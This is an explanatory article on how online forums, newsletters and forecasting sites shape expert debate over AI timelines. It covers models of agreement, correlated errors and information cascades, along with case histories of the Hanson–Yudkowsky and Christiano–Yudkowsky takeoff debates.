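# How online forums and blogs shape expert debate and consensus on AI forecasts

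## Where AI forecasts are argued online

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually give either a probability that this will happen by some date or a median year, by which they think it is as likely as not to have happened. The level is most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though each survey and author defines it differently. Much of the reasoning behind these forecasts appears in blog posts, forum threads and comment sections, often long before a journal could publish it and often instead of in a journal. Forecasters also read each other's arguments there, which may improve their forecasts or only make them more alike.

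### The venues

Most of the long arguments appear on three linked forums. LessWrong is a community site about reasoning and AI, and many researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values) publish there first. The Alignment Forum is its smaller technical offshoot. Anyone can read it, but according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, newcomers become members only by earning the trust of existing members, usually through good posts on LessWrong, and a job in the field is not enough. The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum serves a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, so AI timelines come up there mostly in discussions of grants and careers.

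Personal newsletters, many of them on Substack, reach people who never read forums. Two of the most widely read are Astral Codex Ten, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, and Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly digests. Faster exchanges happen on X, formerly Twitter, where people post charts and one-line forecasts and get replies within minutes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, members enter probabilities on questions that have written rules for settling them. Each question's page shows the community's median forecast and has a comment thread where people post evidence and argue about what the rules mean.

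People argue about AI forecasts online partly because it is faster than publishing papers and partly because they have done so for decades. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers far too long at the frontier. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people who expected machine superintelligence argued about it on mailing lists such as Extropians and SL4. In 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who had founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published long series of essays. LessWrong grew out of those essays in 2009 and let any member post and vote. The EA Forum followed in 2014. LessWrong went quiet in the mid-2010s as its best-known writers left for their own blogs.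 A new team began rebuilding it in 2017 and added the Alignment Forum in 2018, and the EA Forum later adopted the same software.

### How a post travels, and who sees it

Before publishing a post, an author commonly shares a draft as an online document with a handful of people, takes their comments, and later thanks them by name at the end of the post. These readers can catch mistakes, but they tend to be people the author already knows, so they are less likely than an anonymous referee to raise the objections a stranger would.

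The later stages are easy to follow in November 2026. On 5 November METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a report concluding that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Five days later the AI Futures Project, a small group of full-time forecasters, responded in its newsletter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier, said that they had hurried and might have made modelling errors, and asked readers to correct them. Zvi then summarised the post for his own readers in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, disagreed with part of it, and collected reactions from X. When Mother Jones later brought the story to a general audience in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), it was presented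 as a whole community changing its mind.

Authors also post the same piece on several sites. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, announced its expert panel on Substack in *Introducing LEAP* (2025). It linked the announcement from its EA Forum account, where the post received 81 points and 12 comments, and a podcast version came out the same day. Each copy has its own comment section, so a reader of one may never see an objection raised under another.

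On LessWrong and the EA Forum, every post and comment has a karma score, the sum of readers' votes up and down. Members can cast strong votes, which carry more weight the more karma they have earned from earlier writing, so established contributors move scores more than newcomers do. The basic ranking weighs a post's karma against its age, so a new post needs only a few votes to appear near the top, then sinks over the following days unless it gets more. Comments with high karma rise in the thread, and the software collapses those with very low scores. Early votes therefore affect how many people see a post or comment and can vote on it later. Experiments on other sites have tested how much a first vote influences later ones.

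Since 2022, readers have been able to vote separately on a comment's karma and on whether they agree with it. A reader can upvote a comment because it is worth reading and also mark that she thinks it is wrong. Only karma affects the ranking, so an unpopular but careful objection has some chance of staying visible, provided readers keep the two judgements separate. Neither score measures accuracy, since most votes arrive within days, long before anyone can know whether a forecast about 2040 was right.

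### Who counts as an expert

Machine-learning researchers have the most obvious claim to expertise, since they build the systems. The group AI Impacts has surveyed them since 2016, and in December 2024 it wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the results, 10% replied and 1,580 respondents remained in the analysis. AI Impacts thinks that staff of the frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at such venues. The respondents may also not hold their estimates firmly. They gave 2042 as the even-odds year for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap between two such similar-sounding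 events.

Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. It is much less clear whether that skill extends to a technology decades away, and the recent evidence on AI is unfavorable. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and judged that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, as did Todd himself, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months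 is a short test, though, and accurate forecasts of next year's AI systems do not guarantee accurate forecasts of AGI.

Full-time AI forecasters, such as the members of the AI Futures Project, publish explicit models. Their critics object that the circle is narrow. Mother Jones called the people who mainly fear existential risk from AI "a small world" and noted that many of their premises remain hotly contested. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, but *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of forecasts by group, warns that Metaculus forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI to begin with.

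The sharpest disagreement is over the self-taught writers. Many prominent alignment researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing with bringing them into the field, which academics long regarded as fringe. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong that some claims popular there lead established researchers to place its members on "mount stupid", internet slang for the confidence of people who know very little. He also listed the reasons alignment researchers outside universities give for avoiding academic venues, including that they already work with everyone they want to talk to. Transformer, which reports both remarks and complains of insularity, has ties to the field itself through its main funder, Coefficient Giving, a large donor to alignment work.

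In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest on current events, for the first time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* rates AI forecasters as equal to or better than the best humans on conventional questions. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also passed on a caution from researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute that these systems still find conditional questions harder, such as what happens if a given policy passes.

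### How far apart the forecasts are

The best single source on the disagreement is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

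The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and for the year this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. On that assumption, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People often quote the 2050 date without its condition, which makes the panel sound more confident than it was. Someone who shared the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, by 2065. AGI would become more likely than not sometime between those years.

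A median also hides how much panelists differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation across questions in the panel's first waves to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. There are also signs that the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress. In the eighth wave, panelists forecast METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on the time the task takes skilled humans. Experts expected the best horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

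The ninth wave, which closed on 10 June, turned to catastrophic risk. The highlights in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) do not include a new forecast of the year AGI will arrive, but they show why the speed of progress matters to people mainly concerned about danger. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

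| Forecasters | When | Event | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2042 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

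The events in the last two rows are similar, but the institute's version adds a cost limit and requires a majority of the panel to agree that the event has happened. METR's report on Anthropic also appeared between the two forecasts. These differences might explain a gap of several years, but hardly one of two decades.

The newest evidence didn't settle much either. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Zvi thinks the odds of that are somewhat below even. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the same month, Naam argued that benchmark trends are misleading because data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the charts imply. The two camps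 are largely looking at different companies. Naam made little use of data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail, while METR's report was about Anthropic, which redacted the report's most important evidence.

### Four ways a post can change forecasts

A post may supply an argument, as Naam's does. A reader can follow his reasoning to the company data and move her forecast to a later date without knowing or caring who he is. Such arguments can widen the gap between forecasts as easily as narrow it, because readers start with different beliefs about what the data mean.

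Forum posts can correct errors in published forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* appeared on the EA Forum, a commenter noticed a problem with one headline result. The institute had asked panelists what share of the panel would later choose each of three scenarios as the best match for reality, but had reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The commenter asked for second opinions in a short post, which had only 4 points and 2 comments on the EA Forum's *Forecasting* page some weeks later. The commenter was right, and after the pseudonymous blogger titotal raised the issue with the institute, it reworded both its report and its forum post. The best-known correction of this kind concerns AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario.

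Readers may also defer to a post, adopting or leaning towards its forecast because of who wrote it. In Zvi, in *AI #196*|

In the Thanksgiving issue of his weekly digest, one blogger gave thanks that readers trust him to select and pass on information, and that people trust him to distribute large sums of money. Deference can be sensible, since nobody can check everything, but it is hard to separate from argument. Because Anthropic redacted the key evidence, any outsider who moved their forecast to 2027 because of METR's report was relying partly on METR's judgement. A newcomer who treats each of those changed forecasts as independent evidence counts the same report several times.

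Posts can also change who takes part. Yudkowsky's essays drew people into the field, and the tone of LessWrong has kept some academics out. Such changes can shift a group's forecast even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose five forecasters give 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2060, a median of 2040. If the two with the latest dates stop posting, the median of the rest is 2035. Telling changes in membership apart from persuasion requires following the same people over time. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who had completed both the first and eighth waves of its survey.

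## What theory says about forecasters who read each other

When the same people stay in a discussion and their forecasts move closer together, they may have pooled what they know or copied one another. An outsider who sees only the forecasts can't tell which. Economists and statisticians have simple models of both. No forum fits these models exactly, but they help show how much weight agreement deserves, and when.

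### Why lasting disagreement is a puzzle

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a result that seems to rule out lasting disagreement. Suppose Ann and Ben start from the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either sees any evidence. They then learn different things, and each uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, to reach a revised probability, or posterior. Their posteriors for an event must be equal if those posteriors are common knowledge. This is a demanding condition, because Ann must know Ben's posterior, Ben must know that she knows it, she must know that he knows that, and so on without end.

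The proof starts from the most specific fact that is common knowledge between Ann and Ben. That fact covers several separate possibilities, and Ann knows from her private information which one holds. Her posterior must be the same in all of them, say 70%, or it would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given the common fact alone is a weighted average of these identical numbers, so it is also 70%. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so both posteriors equal the probability of the event under their shared prior, given the common fact.

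Two forecasters can know each other's numbers and still disagree. In one of Aumann's examples, the world is in one of four equally likely states, and the event happens in states 1 and 4. Ann learns only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two. Ben learns only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, Ann's probability for the event is one half and Ben's is one third, and each can work out the other's number in advance. But Ben can't rule out state 3, where Ann would not have known his number. If they talk, they reach agreement. When Ben says "one third", he publicly rules out state 4. Ann still says "one half". In state 3 she would have dropped to zero, so Ben can now rule out state 3 too, and he moves to one half.

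Aumann's other example is closer to forecasting. Two people have no idea how biased a coin is. Each tosses it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are now two thirds and one third. When they exchange these numbers, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to one half. But if each may have had several tosses, they can infer much less from the numbers, because three heads in four tosses also lead to two thirds. Since neither knows how much evidence the other has, each may reasonably give more weight to their own tosses, and they would have to keep exchanging revised numbers before they agreed. Similarly, an AGI forecast of 2050 might rest on years of modelling or an afternoon's thought, and readers can't tell which from the date alone.

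The theorem appealed to people who wanted to reason well. In a passage that Econlib (2015) reproduces, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argued that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows, so hearing it should remove any disagreement due to different information. Hanson's blog and its successor covered the subject repeatedly, and LessWrong Wiki's *Aumann's agreement theorem* lists seven related posts.

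Yet AI forecasters who read each other continue to disagree. The AI Futures Project and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are still about two decades apart, and their different definitions explain only part of that gap. The rest implies that at least one of Aumann's assumptions fails. The forecasters may have different priors, for instance about how often a steep technological trend continues. They may lack common knowledge of each other's views. Or they may not trust each other to handle evidence properly. Aumann raised this last possibility himself, writing that disagreement between people who respect each other might be evidence against common priors, but that each might instead suspect the other of systematic bias.

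In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman gave further reason to doubt that Aumann's theorem applies to real disputes. He identified four assumptions that Aumann used in his proof but left out of his statement of the theorem. For example, it must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, and that both update by Bayes' rule. Lederman relaxed the assumptions one at a time and found cases in which people with the same prior and common knowledge of each other's probabilities still disagree. So a lasting dispute over AI timelines doesn't prove that anybody is irrational or dishonest.

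Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people who exchange only probabilities can agree perfectly and still leave most of their information unused. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin in private, and the question is whether the two tosses match. Each says 50%, so they agree at once, but they would have known the answer if they had told each other their results. This is a good reason to prefer a thread full of arguments to a list of predicted dates.

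### Counting the same evidence several times

Unlike the two people in Aumann's theorem, forum readers usually don't know exactly how others formed their opinions, so they can easily mistake several opinions based on one source for separate pieces of evidence.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 4. She reads a new report and judges that its findings are three times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't. This factor of three is the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds by it and gets 3 to 4, or 43%. Now suppose that she instead sees five forecasters she respects move to earlier dates, all because of that report. If she treats them as five independent findings, she multiplies her original odds by three five times and gets 243 to 4, or 98%. Counting the report just twice would give her 69%.

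The blog post *A potential problem with group epistemics* illustrates the same mistake with an example about AGI. Alice looks into whether AGI will arrive within 20 years and becomes more confident that it will. Bob reads mostly the same sources, reaches a similar view, and then becomes more confident still because Alice agrees with him. The author chose AGI on purpose and recommends some skepticism about beliefs common in groups that have little raw evidence but discuss at length how to interpret it.

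The mistake compounds when people post one after another. Suppose each person has one equally strong piece of evidence and adds to it the opinions of everyone who posted earlier, treating them as independent. The third person counts the first person's evidence twice, because it is also part of the second person's opinion. The fourth counts it four times and the fifth eight times. The tenth counts it 256 times and their own evidence only once, so the first person's evidence largely determines the tenth person's opinion.

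The five forecasters' agreement still has some value to the reader. If each checked the report separately, she has more reason to think that it contains no serious error and deserves its likelihood ratio of three. But she can't multiply five ratios of three to get 243, because all five forecasters relied on the same report.

### How many opinions a crowd contains

Forecasters seldom share all of their evidence or none of it. Statisticians describe the cases in between with a correlation, written ρ, which here is 0 if two people's errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, the variance of each one's error is σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of m independent forecasters would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters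 that the crowd is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are about as informative as 1.9 independent ones (20/10.5). Recruiting more people like them hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent forecasters can never exceed 1/ρ, or 2 when the correlation ρ is 0.5.

| Correlation of errors | 5 forecasters are worth | 20 forecasters are worth | 1,000 forecasters are worth |
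|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Adding one equally good outsider, whose errors were unrelated to the group's, would raise the figure from 1.9 to 2.9, a larger gain than another million insiders could provide. To get the full benefit, readers would have to give the outsider's forecast about a third of the total weight. Averaging all 21 forecasts equally would raise the figure only to about 2.1. A poll that counts every forum member equally therefore loses most of the benefit of what an unusual member knows.

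The correlation that matters is between forecasters' errors, and it is easy to confuse with similarity between their forecasts. Twenty people may give nearly the same date because they all made the same mistake or because they are all nearly right. Researchers can calculate the correlation for forecasts of elections or next year's benchmarks once the results are in. They can't yet do this for the arrival of AGI, so anyone who claims that the field really contains two independent opinions, or ten, is guessing the value of ρ.

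### How a cascade starts

In an information cascade, people follow earlier opinions and ignore their own evidence, so later agreement adds no information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even if everyone reasons perfectly and nobody cares about fitting in. The paper models people deciding whether to adopt a behaviour, but the same reasoning applies to forecasters who declare in turn whether AGI will arrive before or after a certain date.

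Both answers start out equally likely. Each person has one private clue, which points to the right answer 70% of the time, and can see earlier people's answers but not their clues.

1. Ann goes first. She has only her own clue, so she follows it.
2. Ben can infer Ann's clue from her answer. If his own clue agrees with it, he gives the same answer. If it conflicts, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin.
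3. Carla sees both answers. If they differ, they cancel out, and she is in the position Ann was in. If both said "before", there is a 75% chance that they are right. (It would be 84% if she knew that their clues matched, but Ben may have tossed a coin.) Suppose Carla's own clue points to "after". This brings "before" down to 57%, which is still better than even, so she says "before" too.
4. Dan knows that Carla would have said "before" whatever her clue was, so her answer tells him nothing. He faces the same choice as she did and makes it the same way, as does everyone after him.

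Ann and Ben both give the right answer 59.5% of the time. Ann is right with probability 0.7, and Ben then agrees with her with probability 0.85, either because his clue is also right or because the coin flip favors her answer. They both give the wrong answer 19.5% of the time. In the remaining 21% of cases they differ, and the process starts again with Carla and Dan. About 25% of the cascades that eventually form are therefore wrong (19.5/(19.5 + 59.5)).

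This figure does not fall as more people join. The thousandth person is still wrong 25% of the time, barely better than the 30% error rate she would have using her own clue alone. If eleven people had instead written down their clues before seeing anyone else's answer, the majority would have been wrong about 8% of the time. A reader who finds a thousand people in agreement should be 75% confident that they are right, because only the first two answers of the cascade contain any information.

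The exact percentage depends on how people settle ties. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review, assumes that someone with evenly balanced evidence follows her own clue instead of tossing a coin. Two matching answers then always mean two matching clues, and 15.5% of cascades are wrong. The group still stops learning after a few people.

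Cascades are also fragile. Because so little evidence supports one, a public fact weaker than a single person's clue can make people use their own clues again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much such facts help when clues are right 75% of the time. With no public information, 81% of cascades are correct. With an average of one public release per thousand people, 86% are correct by the time the thousandth person chooses, and with ten releases, 98% are. When a whole community moves its forecasts within days, as happened after METR's report on Anthropic, a small fact may have broken a cascade. But strong evidence would also move everyone at once, so the speed of the change doesn't show which happened.

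Speaking order matters too. If the best-informed person goes first, even if she is only slightly better informed, everyone else follows her immediately and the group learns only her clue. If she goes last, the others have already revealed some of their clues, and she can still break a mistaken cascade. Forum members therefore learn less from each other when they wait for the most respected forecaster to speak first.

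The main reason to doubt that AI forecasters fall into strict cascades is that they usually give probabilities. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their review that when people can choose any point on a continuous scale, even weak private evidence normally moves the number a little. Later readers can infer that evidence from the number, and the group eventually learns the truth. Forum posts that give reasons reveal even more. Cascades return when the choices are coarse, such as whether to upvote a post, join an organisation or side with the people who have "short timelines". A ceiling on the probabilities people will publish has a similar effect. If nobody dares to publish a probability above 75%, everyone who believes more than that posts the same number, and later readers can't tell how strong each person's evidence is.

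Even when forecasts are given on a continuous scale, readers can recover each forecaster's private evidence only if they know how much of each forecast came from earlier ones. Otherwise they count the same evidence several times.

### When forecasts converge

How convergence affects accuracy follows from an identity that holds for any set of numerical forecasts:

squared error of the crowd's average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the forecasts

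Here the variance is the average squared distance of the forecasts from the crowd's average. A crowd can be far more accurate than its typical member because errors on opposite sides of the truth cancel, and the variance measures how much they cancel.

Suppose AGI arrives in 2040, and three forecasters originally predicted 2030, 2036 and 2048. Their average, 2038, was two years too early. The table shows three discussions they might have had.

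| | Forecasts | Crowd average | Average individual squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any discussion | 2030, 2036, 2048 | 2038 | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 2034, 2037, 2043 | 2038 | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Everyone learns something new and true | 2036, 2039, 2045 | 2040 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| The latest forecaster joins the early camp | 2030, 2036, 2032 | 2032.7 | 60 | 6.2 | 53.8 |

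When all three forecasters move halfway to the average, each becomes more accurate, but the average stays the same and the crowd only looks more certain. When they share real evidence, the variance also falls to 14, but the crowd's forecast improves. An observer who tracked only the spread of the forecasts would see no difference between the two discussions.

The last row shows what happens when discussion reduces only the variance. It persuades the forecaster who had said 2048 to say 2032. She is eight years off either way, so the average individual squared error stays at 60, but she no longer offsets the two early forecasts. The crowd's squared error therefore rises by exactly as much as the variance falls. This discussion produces the tightest consensus of the three, but the crowd's average is now more than seven years off.

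Disagreement isn't valuable in itself. Adding a forecaster who says 2300 would greatly increase the variance, but it would increase the average individual error even more, so the group's average would become less accurate. The identity also applies to averages, while Metaculus and most surveys report medians, which respond differently when one extreme forecaster changes her mind.

In the second row, the forecaster's interests conflict with her readers'. Moving towards the average cut the typical individual's squared error from 60 to 18, so someone planning her career around a forecast would be wise to do it. But readers who collect the revised forecasts get no benefit, and they have a harder time seeing how much the three forecasters originally disagreed.

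### Publishing an independent impression

Forum members try to resolve that conflict by keeping two numbers. The first, an independent impression, is what a forecaster would believe from the arguments alone. The second, an all-things-considered belief, also gives weight to what others believe. In the example above, the three forecasters could all plan around 2038 but keep publishing 2030, 2036 and 2048, so that readers could do the averaging themselves, and only once.

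According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, the idea seems to have started with a comment on Overcoming Bias by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's. Hal Finney then wrote a post about it on the same blog. People rarely used the distinction until around 2017, when Katja Grace applied it in several posts and Gregory Lewis separately came up with "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

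All the models above give some support to publishing impressions. In the cascade model, Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a group may do better if nobody sees the early choices until several people have chosen. Publishing impressions is a voluntary version of this. It also removes one source of double counting, since Bob no longer adjusts his published number merely because of what Alice believes.

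Forecasters who state independent impressions can still be relying on shared evidence. An independent impression may take full account of other people's reasons, as long as it ignores the fact that they hold the view. If five people read the same report and each honestly states an independent impression, that report influences all five numbers. A statistician would not call these forecasts independent, because "independent" here only means free of deference.

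A deeper objection is that people can't cleanly separate the two numbers. Someone who has spent years on LessWrong has learned there which arguments count as serious, which trends to extrapolate and which objections she can ignore. She may have forgotten where she learned most of this, and it now feels like her own judgement. The forum's entry on the concept quotes an early version of this worry, which asks whether a view someone adopted long ago is her impression or her belief. She also chooses what to read, and if she reads only forecasters she already trusts, she defers to them before weighing any arguments.

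An all-things-considered number is hard to produce because the forecaster has to decide whose views to include. The LessWrong essay *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* argues that there is no neutral way to defer, because choosing superforecasters favours a good track record, choosing the heads of AI companies favours inside information, and choosing LessWrong favours that community's standards of reasoning. The author had half-seriously considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around that person's forecast.

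These objections are a strong reason to doubt that a published impression is free of other forecasters' influence, but a weaker reason to stop publishing impressions. A forecaster who writes "2035 on my own reading, 2040 after taking others into account" has probably got the first number slightly wrong. Her readers can still see roughly how much she deferred and in which direction, which they could not have worked out from "2040" alone.

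### Asking the same AI systems

Forecasters who never read each other's forecasts could still make similar errors if they all ask the same AI system for advice. Spiro (2026) argues in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that this could make many apparently separate forecasters behave like a few. Spiro tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions whose answers were already known, and measured each model's error as its probability minus the outcome (0 or 1). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

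Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, according to the formula for correlated opinions, though Spiro gives 1.3. Consulting a second and third model would therefore add little more than asking the first again, even though different companies built them. Spiro suggests that the overlap comes from similar training text, designs and methods of refinement with human feedback, but he did not test which of these matters.

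The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how alike the models are. When something happens that hardly anyone expected, every forecaster errs in the same direction, so the errors of any two sensible people would also be somewhat correlated. Spiro contrasts the figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 within human crowds, but he took that range from an older study rather than from human forecasts on the same questions. The models are also old, and AI systems have since become good enough to win a Metaculus tournament, though higher accuracy would not by itself make their remaining errors independent.

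Spiro also looked for signs that the models had already influenced people. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and compared the Metaculus community's forecasts from the two periods. The community had moved towards the models' answers, but it had also moved towards the truth, and once he allowed for that, he found no statistically significant effect of the models. The test was weak, with only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, and the comparison ended shortly after February 2023, when few forecasters can have been relying on AI advice. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to the three models, which were much less accurate than they were. The best systems now forecast as well as they do, so they have more reason to defer. If many do, each may become more accurate, but their errors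 may also become more alike.

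## Case histories: takeoff speed and biological anchors

Two long disputes among AI forecasters, both involving Yudkowsky, left an unusually full public record of who gave which number, when, and why. One is about takeoff speed, or how abruptly AI would go from matching people to far surpassing them. The other is about biological anchors, a method that uses estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast AI timelines.

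### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that once an AI could improve its own design, each improvement would make the next one easier to find. He thought a single project might go from an unimpressive system to one far beyond human ability within weeks or less, before anyone else could catch up.

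Hanson thought ability comes from many tools and pieces of knowledge, too many for one team to build alone. He expected firms to buy, sell and copy improvements, so the whole economy would speed up together. He thought this could happen quickly. He had argued from the earlier shifts to farming and industry that another such shift might cut the time the world economy takes to double from about 15 years to weeks or months. The main disagreement was over whether one project could get far ahead of all the others.

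Yudkowsky and Hanson did not persuade each other, and they never agreed on a short-term prediction that might have shown who was right. After nine years, they still disagreed about what would count as evidence. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games and beat every earlier program. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side, but Hanson replied that another powerful tool for a narrow class of problems was little evidence about AI in general.

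### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argued for a slow takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* and defined it in measurable terms. In a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is still extremely fast by historical standards. Christiano stressed that in a slow takeoff AI transforms the world before anyone builds a superintelligence, so its large effects come sooner than in a fast one.

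On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky read through the essay in a group chat, writing his objections as he went. In the transcript, he and Christiano first argued over this wording, which Yudkowsky called disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to be further in the future. Their more substantial dispute was about what comes before the final leap. Yudkowsky thought someone might find an algorithm unlike current ones that could do science as well as people without enormous amounts of computing power. Christiano found it implausible that the world would see such a leap at the end with nothing comparable beforehand.

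EfficientZero, a new AI system, soon provided a possible test. It had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. When the conversation resumed in November, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether this was the kind of jump that Christiano's view ruled out. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, falsified that view as applied to current AI. He had first compared the 100,000 frames with 200 million for DeepMind's earlier MuZero, but the two figures were for different levels of performance. The independent researcher Gwern estimated that the most comparable version of MuZero would have needed only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero.

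Christiano answered that a fourfold gain was unremarkable on a task where he guessed progress had been fourfold in one recent year and twofold in the next. Few people were working on it, and MuZero had not even held the record. His view rested on two generalisations: giant jumps are rare where many people are already making steady progress, and many people will work on anything worth a lot of money. Transformative AI would be worth a great deal, so he expected it to come from a crowded field. When Yudkowsky pressed him on this, Christiano agreed that his whole view depended on it. He said that a big commercial application built on a clever insight in a neglected field would seriously challenge his view. For instance, he would be really surprised if the Atari method turned out to be a crucial ingredient for robotics.

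The exchange clarified their central disagreement, which was whether the decisive advance could come from a field that hardly anyone was working in. Neither man announced a new probability of a fast takeoff as a result. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano named too few concrete events that his view allowed or ruled out, and Christiano offered to make predictions about future results.

### The Olympiad forecasts

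Christiano and Yudkowsky did record a prediction about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for the world's best school students. Christiano's wording is quoted in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem. According to the market's description, Yudkowsky had spent less time on his estimate and put the chance of gold above 16%.

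Christiano had started lower, early in the conversation, putting the chance of an AI with this ability by the end of 2025 at under 4%. He explained on the market's page that he raised his estimate after looking at past problems and the scores that earn medals. This is the clearest change in a forecast in the exchange, and he didn't attribute it to any of Yudkowsky's arguments. Looking for something to bet on with Yudkowsky had given him a reason to check the facts.

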